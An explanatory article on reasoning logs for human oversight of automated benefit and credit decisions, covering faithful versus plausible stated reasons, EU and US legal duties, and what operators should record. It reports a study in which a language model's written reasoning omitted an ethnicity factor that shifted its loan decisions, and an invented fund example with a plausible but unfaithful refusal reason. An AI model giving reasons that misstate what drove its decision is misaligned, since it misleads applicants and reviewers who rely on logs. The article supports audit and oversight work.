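# Reasoning logs and their use for human oversight of automated decisions

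## Reasoning logs and the questions a reviewer asks of them

A reasoning log is a stored record of a decision and the reasons for it. Benefit agencies, lenders, insurers and grant-making bodies can keep one when software helps decide who receives money. One part, the event record, lists the inputs the system received, the versions of the software and rules, the times, the output, and anything staff did afterwards. The other part, the stated reasons, lists the factors cited for or against the decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the related term *audit trail* for a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that also covers a model's training, testing and deployment, and the approvals people gave along the way.

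### Who takes part in an automated decision

An automated allocation or payment decision determines whether someone gets money or some other scarce good, with software doing part or all of the work. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses a broad definition that covers both software that makes the decision itself and software that only supplies information to a human who then decides.

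The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses both arrangements. It pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. If a claim for this benefit passes all the automation rules, software can process it from receipt to decision letter with no human involvement, according to the department's inspector general in *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026). Claims that the software cannot grant go to staff. By contrast, a VA technology official told Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim, as FedScoop reported in *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*.

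The same parties are usually involved either way. The applicant asks for the money. The operator uses the system to decide cases. The provider built the model, and is often a separate company that doesn't let the operator see the model's inner workings. A reviewer checks decisions, either on the operator's behalf or as an outside auditor. An appeal body, such as a tribunal or an ombudsman, hears applicants who dispute the result.

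Applicants, auditors and staff want different things from a log. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, points out in *What goes into an explanation?* that an applicant may use the reasons to challenge a decision or to work out what to change before trying again. Auditors and staff may need a different level of detail. Cobbe and colleagues caution against recording only what the model did. Faults often start elsewhere, in the purpose someone chose for the model or in a bad assumption about its use, and a partial record can lead an investigator to look in the wrong place.

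### An invented hardship fund

The recurring example is an invented fund that receives 10,000 applications a month, each for a payment of $600, so up to $6 million a month depends on its decisions. To qualify, an applicant must live in the district, have a household income below $2,500 a month, and supply a document from the past 60 days that shows a sudden loss of income or an unavoidable bill. A language model reads each form and its attachments, approves or refuses the payment, and writes its reasons in the log. Staff could not easily read everything themselves, because at ten minutes a file, 10,000 files would occupy about ten people full time.

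One refusal runs as follows.

> Decision: refuse. The applicant reports losing shifts at work last month. The fund requires a document from the past 60 days that shows the loss of income. The only attachment is a bank statement, which shows deposits but no employer and no change in hours or pay. The application does not meet the document requirement.

Some real schemes come fairly close. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) describes how language models in Portugal support human reviewers of citizens' claims for the cost of energy-saving home improvements, but do not make the decisions alone.

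### Where recorded reasons come from

The refusal reads like something a caseworker might have written. Its value to a reviewer depends on how it got into the log.

The simplest kind of recorded reason is an executed rule. A person writes a condition, ordinary software tests it against the data, and the log stores the result. If the fund had a line of code that refused everyone with an income of $2,500 or more, the logged reason, "income limit exceeded", would also be the cause of the refusal. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that the rules and the inputs are enough to reconstruct such a decision. The weak point is the data. The VA's system extracts its facts from scanned death certificates and application forms, and if it misreads a scan, the decision can be wrong even when the rule is executed correctly.

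A scoring model learns from past cases how much weight to give each feature of a new case. It combines the weighted features into a score, and the decision depends on whether the score passes a cut-off. In the simplest version, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is the value of a feature and each w is its weight, so the log can list each product as that feature's contribution. A more complicated model's score is harder to split this way, and the contributions in the log may then come from a second calculation that only approximates the first.

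The cut-off is as important to log as the score. Solozobov gives the example of a transaction that scores 0.72 for risk where human review starts at 0.75. It passes, and later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator needs both numbers to determine whether the model misjudged the transaction or 0.75 was the wrong cut-off for transactions of that type.

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text one word or piece of a word at a time, with each new piece depending on what is already there. Written reasoning that the model produces before its answer is called chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model first works out the third side, 13 cm, and then adds the three lengths to get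 30 cm.

Because the steps come first, the answer can draw on them, and the model may be unable to solve hard problems without them. But the answer doesn't necessarily draw on them. Barez and colleagues explain that these models carry out many computations in parallel, and a single line of prose can leave out some that mattered to the answer.

Staff may get an after-the-fact explanation of a refusal by asking the model that made it or by giving the outcome to another model. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 language models explain denials that rule systems had already issued, so the models had played no part in the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had warned that a generator trained on examples of explanations learns to write convincing prose, with no guarantee that the prose matches the process behind the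 decision. In benefit cases, according to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), a standard language-model pipeline offers at best a summary with no formal tie to the conditions in the statute.

Reasoning written before a decision and an explanation written after it can look identical in a log, and the reasons given for the fund's refusal could be either. Much depends on the order of fields in the output template. If the model writes nothing before filling in "decision" and then "reasons", the reasons are an after-the-fact explanation, even though both fields arrive within the same second.

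Many systems mix these kinds of reason, and a good log records them separately. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker in which ordinary code tests quantities and exclusions, while a language model judges only whether the clinical notes support each billed item. Each finding gets its own entry. The model's judgment that the notes support or contradict an item counts only if the model quotes the notes word for word.

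On 36 synthetic cases, this design matched the reference answers more often than the model alone did for two of the four models, and less often for the other two. Accuracy is therefore not the reason to adopt it. Its advantage is that a reviewer can see which findings came from code and which from a model. The quotation proves that the words are in the notes, but not that they influenced the model.

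### Completeness, justification and cause

A reviewer can ask three questions about a log entry, each requiring different evidence: whether the record is complete and unaltered, whether the stated reason would justify the decision, and whether that reason caused the decision.

Operators often use digital signatures and hash chains to guard against tampering. In a hash chain, each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later edit breaks the sequence. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out that these methods protect only the entries that exist. An unrecorded event leaves the chain intact, and a reviewer needs a second record, not written by the logging system, to find it. The hardship fund could compare its logged approvals with the bank's list of payments. Refusals involve no payment, so to find missing ones the fund would also have to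 compare the log with an independent count of applications received.

To judge whether a refusal was justified, a reviewer checks the evidence and the rules. In this case, the reviewer checks whether the file lacks a document showing lost income and whether the fund's rules make that a ground for refusal. Neither check requires any knowledge of the model, but both require more than software that confirms someone has filled in the form. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested a format for decision records and found that its validator accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the route of challenge were all empty. Brandes also distinguishes the truth of a record from the correctness of the decision, since a true and detailed record of a wrong decision lets someone find the error. People may still disagree about what counts as a good justification, and *Conceptualising Contestability*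 (2021) notes that the decision-maker and the person affected may not find the same one useful.

A reason that justifies a decision can also be a poor guide to what the applicant should do next. In one of Arunkumar V's cases, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact bars admission. The model's explanation cites only the assets, which is true and would justify the denial. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and reapplies, it will be denied again because of the home.

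The cause of a decision is the hardest of these matters to establish. Stated reasons are *faithful* if they correctly report what caused the decision, and *plausible* if they convince a reader, whether or not they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg, who urged researchers to keep the terms separate, argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers have since proposed more formal criteria. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024), the way language models learn favours plausibility in their explanations of themselves.

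Checking the logged reasons against the file does not show how the model reached its decision. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen job applicants, examines whether the models' assessments stay consistent with the résumé, and states that this consistency does not establish what the model computed.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that in a test on loan applications, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 decided differently on identical finances depending on the applicant's stated ethnicity. The effect favoured minority applicants, and the model's written reasoning mentioned it only 1.7 percent of the time. Ethnicity was an unmentioned factor here, meaning a feature of the case that shifts decisions without appearing among the reasons. In one example, a janitor reported an income of $156,564, and the model questioned the figure for one ethnicity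 but not for the other. Doubting that figure is sensible, so a reviewer who saw only the file where the model questioned it would have had little reason to suspect bias.

The fund's refusal can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a reviewer finds that the log matches the independent count of applications and that its chain is intact. The file does lack the required document. The reviewer runs the same file through the model ten more times and gets ten refusals. The reviewer then changes only the applicant's address, from a homeless shelter to a private flat, and ten further runs give ten approvals. The document is still missing in those ten runs, and the fund has no rule about types of housing.

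The record is complete and the stated reason is plausible, since the missing document is a valid ground for refusal. But the reason is unfaithful. It does not account for the model's decision, because the model approves the same application with the same document missing when the address is a flat. An appeal body looking at this file alone might still uphold the refusal. The problem is bigger for the operator, which may be enforcing a rule against people in shelters and waiving it for people in flats, while recording a plausible reason for every refusal.

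A log can also accurately state the reason for a wrong decision. For example, it might cite a payment the applicant received from the fund last year. If deleting this payment from the file turns refusals into approvals, the stated reason did cause the decision. But if the fund has no rule against repeat payments, the refusal is wrong, and a reviewer can find the error by comparing the log with the rules.

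At the VA, most of the problems were in the records themselves. VA OIG, the inspector general's office, estimated that software granted about 8,100 death-benefit claims between September 2023 and August 2024. The available evidence supported most of the grants, and their causes are fairly clear because the software executes fixed rules. Yet in at least 8,000 cases the decision or the letter had a legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence or a missing finding in the claimant's favour. Errors that led to improper payments were far less common, affecting at least 2 percent of cases and costing at least $2.7 million. The department's own checklist for automated claims focused on whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right result, so it did not cover most of the defects in the paperwork.

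## Which records and reasons the law requires

When an automated system refuses an application, the operator can have separate duties to keep a record of what happened, give the applicant reasons, and have a member of staff with the power to step in. One log may serve all three purposes, but meeting one duty does not meet the others. For example, a fund could keep flawless event records but tell applicants nothing, or send every applicant a careful letter of reasons without giving any of its staff the authority to change the result.

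The duties depend on where the operator works and what it provides. The hardship fund would face different rules depending on whether it was in Europe or the United States, and whether it was a public scheme, a charity or a lender.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act applies its duties on logs and oversight to "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the wording of point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Point 5(b) covers systems that assess creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud.

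The hardship fund's model would probably fall under point 5(a) if a city council ran the fund, but probably not if a private charity ran it with its own money, because the charity would not be acting for a public authority.

The council could not avoid the high-risk label by having staff confirm each decision. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, according to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. Cuatrecasas' summary, *Draft guidelines AI systems*, adds that a system that produces a specific recommendation does not count as merely preparatory. But the Commission places a system outside point 5(a) if it only indicates which body or caseworker should assess an application.

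### Article 12 covers events, not reasons

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these records should help identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and let the operator (the Act's term is "deployer") monitor the system in use.

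The Article does not mention reasons. It specifies log contents in detail only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The provider of a benefits system has no such list and must work out which events to log for the three purposes.

The better reading of Article 12 is that it requires only a log of events. One could argue that it also requires reasons indirectly, because nobody can identify a risk without knowing why the system decides as it does. But in the example of the fund that refuses people in shelters, an auditor could find the pattern by comparing inputs with outcomes, which is event data, while the stated reasons would have hidden it. If the model writes out its reasoning, the text may belong in the log as part of the system's output, but Article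 12 does not require the text to be true.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs are incomplete even as records of events. They cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, but not failures in how people and software share the work, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised. On that view, the fund might have to log whether a caseworker opened the file before confirming a refusal. It would then have to record more events, but would still have no duty to record why the model refused.

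Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26 requires the same of the operator. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the operator must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for the fund if applicants had a year to appeal. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the fund may control only some of the logs, and its contract should specify who keeps the rest.

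### What human oversight requires

Article 14 mainly binds the provider, which must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

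Under Article 26, the operator must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell people when they are subject to the use of a high-risk system and monitor how the system works in practice. If it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk covered by the Act, including a risk to fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Finding that the fund's model treats shelter addresses differently could well trigger these duties.

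These rules don't require a caseworker to read all 10,000 applications a month. Article 14 requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identifications. In other cases, oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The fund could meet the duty with a small team that monitors results, examines selected files and has real power to reverse a refusal.

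Article 14 does not require the system to give reasons either, although stated reasons may be among the tools that help people interpret its output. If a provider offers them for that purpose, an overseer who relies on an unfaithful reason will misread the decision.

### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 contains the AI Act's only duty to explain a particular decision to the person affected. It applies when an operator bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, that person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

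The right in Article 86 covers decisions in which a human took part, as long as the decision rests on the system's output. It applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right. For that reason, a contributor writing for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on public values and algorithms, expects it to have limited practical effect and describes it as overshadowed by the equivalent right in data-protection law. The European consumers' organisation BEUC, which campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

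### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU product-safety laws.

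If a high-risk system is on the market before its start date, the Act applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A council that launched the hardship fund in early 2027 and did not change the design could therefore have more than three years to prepare. Switching to a different language model in 2028 might count as a significant change and end the grace period early.

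It is harder to tell when Article 86 takes effect. The omnibus postponed three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in the ninth. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a compliance briefing, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for provisions that the omnibus did not postpone, so people can apparently already demand explanations.

But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. The grace period for older systems is also worded to cover the whole Act, not just the postponed chapter. An applicant who invoked Article 86 in late 2026 could make an argument from the text, but the operator would have a fairly strong reply. An operator who wants to be safe can prepare the explanations now, particularly since data-protection law may require similar ones.

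### What the GDPR requires an operator to explain

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their data if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the operator must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

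A council would probably need to rely on a law, and that law must contain its own safeguards. The fund would face a further difficulty because medical bills reveal health data. Article 22 allows automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in both cases.

Article 15(1)(h) adds the duty to explain. A person subject to an automated decision of this kind can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract.

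In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had turned down a customer, CK, after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was wrong, because the score showed very good credit but the actual profiling had led the operator to treat CK as unable to pay €10 a month.

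The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. If the company's actual profiling differed from what it had described, it had to explain how the actual profiling produced the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The operator must explain the result even if the system is complex, which matters for anyone who uses a language model.

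Under the judgment, the national court could find an explanation of profiling like CK's sufficient if it tells the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The fund could write, for example, "with a pay slip showing fewer hours, the decision would have been approval", if that were true.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive much more, including the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted CK to receive the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's own, so that CK could check the explanation. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as the standard, and CK was entitled to a true explanation but not necessarily to everything needed to prove it.

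If the fund has staff sign off each refusal to stay outside these rules, so that no decision is solely automated, it may still fall under them. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that under SCHUFA, an earlier CJEU case on credit scores, the score itself counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The ruling does not apply directly to the fund, because its caseworkers are not a third party and a grant is not a contract of that kind. But if the caseworkers confirm nearly everything the model recommends, the fund will find it hard to show that a human made the decisions.

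### Trade secrets as a limit on explanation

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. A language model provider might argue the same about its model's internal workings or its instructions for scoring applicants.

The GDPR protects trade secrets to some extent, but the CJEU rejected an automatic exemption for them. When an operator believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when a business secret was at stake was incompatible with the GDPR, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

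Secrecy therefore limits what the applicant sees more than what the regulator sees. An operator that buys its model from someone else cannot hand over information it never had, so the fund should secure access for regulators and courts when it signs the contract. The fund can often avoid a conflict with secrecy, because telling an applicant which facts changed the result does not normally reveal how the model works internally.

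### US benefits: notice, hearings and the grounds on record

The US has no single federal law that matches the AI Act or the GDPR. For public benefits, much of the duty to give reasons comes from the Constitution's guarantee of due process and from the rules on judicial review of agencies.

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Recipients were entitled to timely notice stating the reasons for the proposed cut, and at the hearing they could present evidence and question adverse witnesses before an impartial decision-maker. The decision had to rest solely on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing. To show that it did, the decision-maker should state the reasons and identify the evidence relied on, but need not write a full formal opinion.

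Later law requires less for some benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court did not require a full hearing before the government stopped disability payments. It told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, but applicants to the hardship fund are asking for a single payment. The Supreme Court has not settled how far due process protects first-time applicants, although lower courts have often protected them where the rules give anyone who qualifies a right to payment. If a US county turned the fund into a monthly benefit and let the model stop payments, *Goldberg* would apply much more directly. It usually would not apply to a private charity, because the Constitution's due process rules bind government.

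A different rule stops an agency from defending a decision in court on grounds it did not give when it made the decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they bought while the company was reorganising, relying on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the commission's order, and would not uphold it on other grounds that the commission put forward in court. The commission then reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience and its statutory role, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

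A court judges a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Many state courts apply a similar rule to state agencies. An explanation that a language model generates after someone appeals cannot fix a decision that had no adequate reason on record. To be useful, a log must show that the reason existed when the agency decided, and the agency must have adopted that reason as its own.

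### US credit: the factors actually considered

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough.

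The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if its relevance would puzzle the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. For consumer credit, lenders must generally keep applications and related records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum.

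The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on lenders that use complex algorithms. It took the position that a lender cannot excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by saying its model is hard to understand, and cannot pick the closest item on the bureau's sample form if that item is not the real reason. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so a lender should confirm a circular's status before relying on it. Withdrawing a circular would not remove the underlying duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

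Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, write that some places, including the US and the EU, already give credit applicants a right to explanation in some circumstances. They argue that the UK should create its own statutory right.

Regulation B would not cover the hardship fund, because a payment that nobody has to repay is not credit. It could apply if the fund offered $600 loans instead.

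### Adequate reasons and faithful ones

In the shelter example, the missing document is an adequate reason for refusal because the fund's rules allow it, but it is not a faithful one. The table shows whether an adequate but unfaithful reason would satisfy each rule, assuming the rule applies.

| Rule | What the operator or provider owes | Is an adequate but unfaithful reason enough? |
|---|---|---|
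| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Event records | The rule requires no reasons |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Human oversight | The rule requires no reasons, but a misleading one can undermine oversight |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Unsettled, probably not |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied | No |
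| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Notice, a hearing and stated reasons | No, if the decision rested on something outside the rules and evidence |
| *SEC v. Chenery* | A defence on the grounds given at the time | Often, unless there is evidence of pretext |
| Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | No |

Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role as well as the "main elements" of the decision. An operator could argue that the main elements of the refusal are the document rule and the missing document, but an explanation that left out the address would misdescribe what the system did. If courts follow the reasoning in the Dun & Bradstreet case, they will expect an accurate explanation.

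An adequate reason is most likely to suffice under *Chenery*. Courts reviewing an agency do not usually investigate what an official was thinking, and they generally accept a sound reason that the official recorded at the time. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), however, the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. With a language model, rerunning the file with a different address could provide comparable evidence. The applicant could also argue that the fund treats similar cases differently, which may be unlawful whatever reason the log contains.

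The GDPR and Regulation B are much stricter, but an applicant may be unable to tell that an operator has broken them. In the Austrian case, the disclosed score contradicted the refusal, so the error was visible. The applicant in the shelter would see no contradiction, because the document really is missing.

The check therefore falls to regulators and courts, or to the fund itself before it sends the letter. The CJEU's suggestion to explain how different data would have changed the result helps here, because the fund can test such a statement by rerunning the application with one fact changed. To do this, it must have kept the original file and still be able to use the same version of the model.

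## Choosing what the log records

A reviewer who has only the original file and the model version can rerun a decision only roughly. The output also depends on the operator's instructions, any documents the system looked up, and settings that most staff never see. If any of these has changed, the reviewer is testing a different system. The hardship fund would need to store all of them for each application, along with the file and the model version.

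| Field | What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The form and attachments exactly as the model received them, including text that software read from scans | The reviewer reads a clear original and never learns that the model received a garbled copy |
| Retrieved documents | The passages themselves, with their version | The rerun uses rules that have changed since |
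| Prompt | The complete instructions and the output template | Nobody can tell whether the model wrote its reasons before or after the decision |
| Model | The provider's exact version name | The reviewer blames the applicant's details for a change that an update caused |
| Settings | Reasoning effort, mode and length limits, including those left at their defaults | The rerun gives the model more or less room to reason |
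| Output | The whole response and its completion status | A response that broke off looks like a refusal |
| Human actions | Each edit, with the text before and after, the person, the time and the reason | A caseworker's decision looks like the model's |

Privacy is a better reason than storage costs to leave information out of the log. At five megabytes per application, 10,000 applications a month would take up about 50 gigabytes, which is too little for the cost to matter.

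Default reasoning levels are easy to overlook, and they differ between models. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, the default is "high" for Gemini 3 Flash, "medium" for Gemini 3.5 Flash and "minimal" for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If the fund switched from Gemini 3 Flash to either of the others and logged only "default", the log would not show that the new model was doing less reasoning on each file. OpenAI lets operators change the reasoning effort partway through a conversation, but each response still reports the effort set in the request, so the fund would have to log the change itself.

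Completion status can determine the outcome of a case. An OpenAI model that reaches its length limit while still reasoning may return no visible answer, only the status "incomplete". If the fund's software treated everything except "approve" as a refusal, it would refuse an application that the model had not finished processing.

Rerunning a model from even a complete record may not reproduce its decision. Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Operators often set it to zero to make reruns nearly identical. But according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's newer models accept only the default temperature, and the October 2026 version of its programming interface rejects the setting for every model.

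The fund should therefore store what the model wrote and treat reruns as a sample. If the model refuses a file in all ten runs, its true refusal rate could still be as low as 74 percent. A model with that rate would refuse ten times in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a checklist from the EU's data-protection supervisor, advises buyers to ask whether the system records human overrides and the reasons for them. It also warns that reviewers may have to justify disagreeing with the system more fully than agreeing with it. If the fund's form requires a paragraph from caseworkers who overrule the model but only a click from those who agree, tired caseworkers will agree to save effort. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive.

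### What providers return of the model's reasoning

Operators are less likely to have the written reasoning than any other part of the output. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the full text from operators who use their models through the standard interfaces, and provide at most a summary.

| Provider | Full written reasoning | Summary | What arrives if the operator changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
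| OpenAI | Withheld | On request | No summary |
| Anthropic | Encrypted copy only | On request for newer models | An empty field for newer models |
| Google (Gemini 3 and 2.5) | Encrypted copy only | On request, sometimes empty | The final output only |

The Google row comes from Google's *Gemini thinking*, which dates from May 2026 and does not cover Gemini 4. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows describe those companies' services as of November 2026. OpenAI may also require operators to verify their organisation before they can get summaries from its latest models.

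Some services return encrypted copies of the model's reasoning. An operator can store these copies and pass them back to the provider so that the model can continue its reasoning, but neither the operator nor an appeal body can read them.

A summary is a weaker record than it looks. Anthropic uses a separate model to summarise the deciding model's reasoning. AWS's *Extended thinking*, which covers earlier Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, warned that the instructions given to the summarising model could change. The fund's summaries could therefore change in style or content while the deciding model stayed the same. Even a perfect summary would misrepresent how the model reached its decision if the reasoning it condensed did so.

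An empty summary field may mean either that the operator never asked for a summary or that the model did too little reasoning to summarise. The fund needs to log its display setting to tell these apart.

According to AWS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but customers who wanted the same from Claude 4 models had to contact their account team. An operator can still get the full reasoning by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. The operator can also keep the exact version for as long as it likes, but it has to run the machines and may have to accept a less capable model.

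Asking the model to include its reasoning in the answer doesn't get around the restriction. Anthropic warns that several of its newer models may refuse such a request. The fund can still ask the model which rule the application fails and which document shows it, but the answer is a justification written for the reader, and the fund should label it that way in the log.

### Reasons before or after the decision

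A model's written reasons can influence its decision only if it writes them first. Reasons it writes afterwards are often shorter and clearer, so they suit a letter to the applicant. If the fund wants both, it can ask the model for findings, then the decision, then a short explanation, and store each separately.

Hidden reasoning makes it harder to ensure that the reasons come before the decision. Even if the template puts "reasons" above "decision", the model may already have reached a refusal in reasoning that the provider withholds, so the visible reasons can be an after-the-fact explanation. Turning the hidden reasoning off would prevent this, but operators can't always do so. Anthropic allows it for Claude Haiku 5.5 except at the two highest effort levels, and doesn't allow it for Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI doesn't allow it for GPT-6.2 Astra either. Turning it off may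 also reduce accuracy on difficult files.

People also write their reasons after deciding, even when a form is designed to record them along the way. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) introduced the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, to guide disability examiners through a claim step by step and produce an official explanation from their entries. *The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, describes a state agency with four offices, only one of which had received training from the eCAT team. The other three offices reported that most of their examiners decided the claim first and filled in eCAT afterwards. As a result, the explanation did not always contain the whole rationale.

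The fund could detect this habit among its own caseworkers by recording when they enter each finding and when they choose the outcome. If all the findings appear in the last thirty seconds, the caseworker probably wrote them to fit the outcome.

### Free text or fixed codes

Free text can describe any reason, but someone has to read it. Fixed codes are easy to count, and software can check them against the rules. But a code's usefulness depends on the list it comes from, as New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development found with its emergency food grants.

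When staff at New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) decline a grant, they select a reason, and some of the available reasons make sense only for other kinds of payment. In *MSD told thousands food was 'not an essential need'* (2026), 1News found that staff had given that reason for declining food grants more than 8,000 times in six years. The ministry replied that staff had selected the wrong code in 0.094 percent of more than 8.5 million applications, and that a wrong code did not mean the decision was wrong.

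That percentage understates the problem, because an approved application needs no decline code. The ministry approves about 94 to 96 percent of food grant applications, so the wrong code appeared in roughly 2 percent of refusals.

A letter that gives the wrong reason for a decision can hide the reason an applicant might want to challenge. In The Spinoff's *Ministry apologises after beneficiary told food 'not an essential need'* (2026), a student describes being told that she had reached a monthly limit of $100, but her letter said that food was not an essential need. If the letter had stated the limit, she could have checked it or asked for an exception. Newshub's *Ministry of Social Development clarifies food is 'essential'* (2021) reports an earlier case in which a woman heard on the phone that she had spent previous grants on vet bills, and then received a letter with the same wrong reason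 as the student's.

Yet codes also allowed 1News to count the errors. When asked about food grants at one service centre, the Ministry of Social Development (2026) could list the refusals by reason, but it declined to count the people who had left without a decision because staff would have had to read individual files. Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that the ministry also could not say how many people had wrongly had their benefits suspended. If the ministry had recorded its reasons for declining food grants only as free text, the letters might have been more accurate, but nobody could easily have found out how many were wrong.

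The fund should therefore use both codes and written explanations. Its form can limit the codes to those that apply to hardship payments and require a sentence linking the chosen code to the file. If the fund counted the uses of each code every month, it would notice an absurd reason long before it had appeared 8,000 times.

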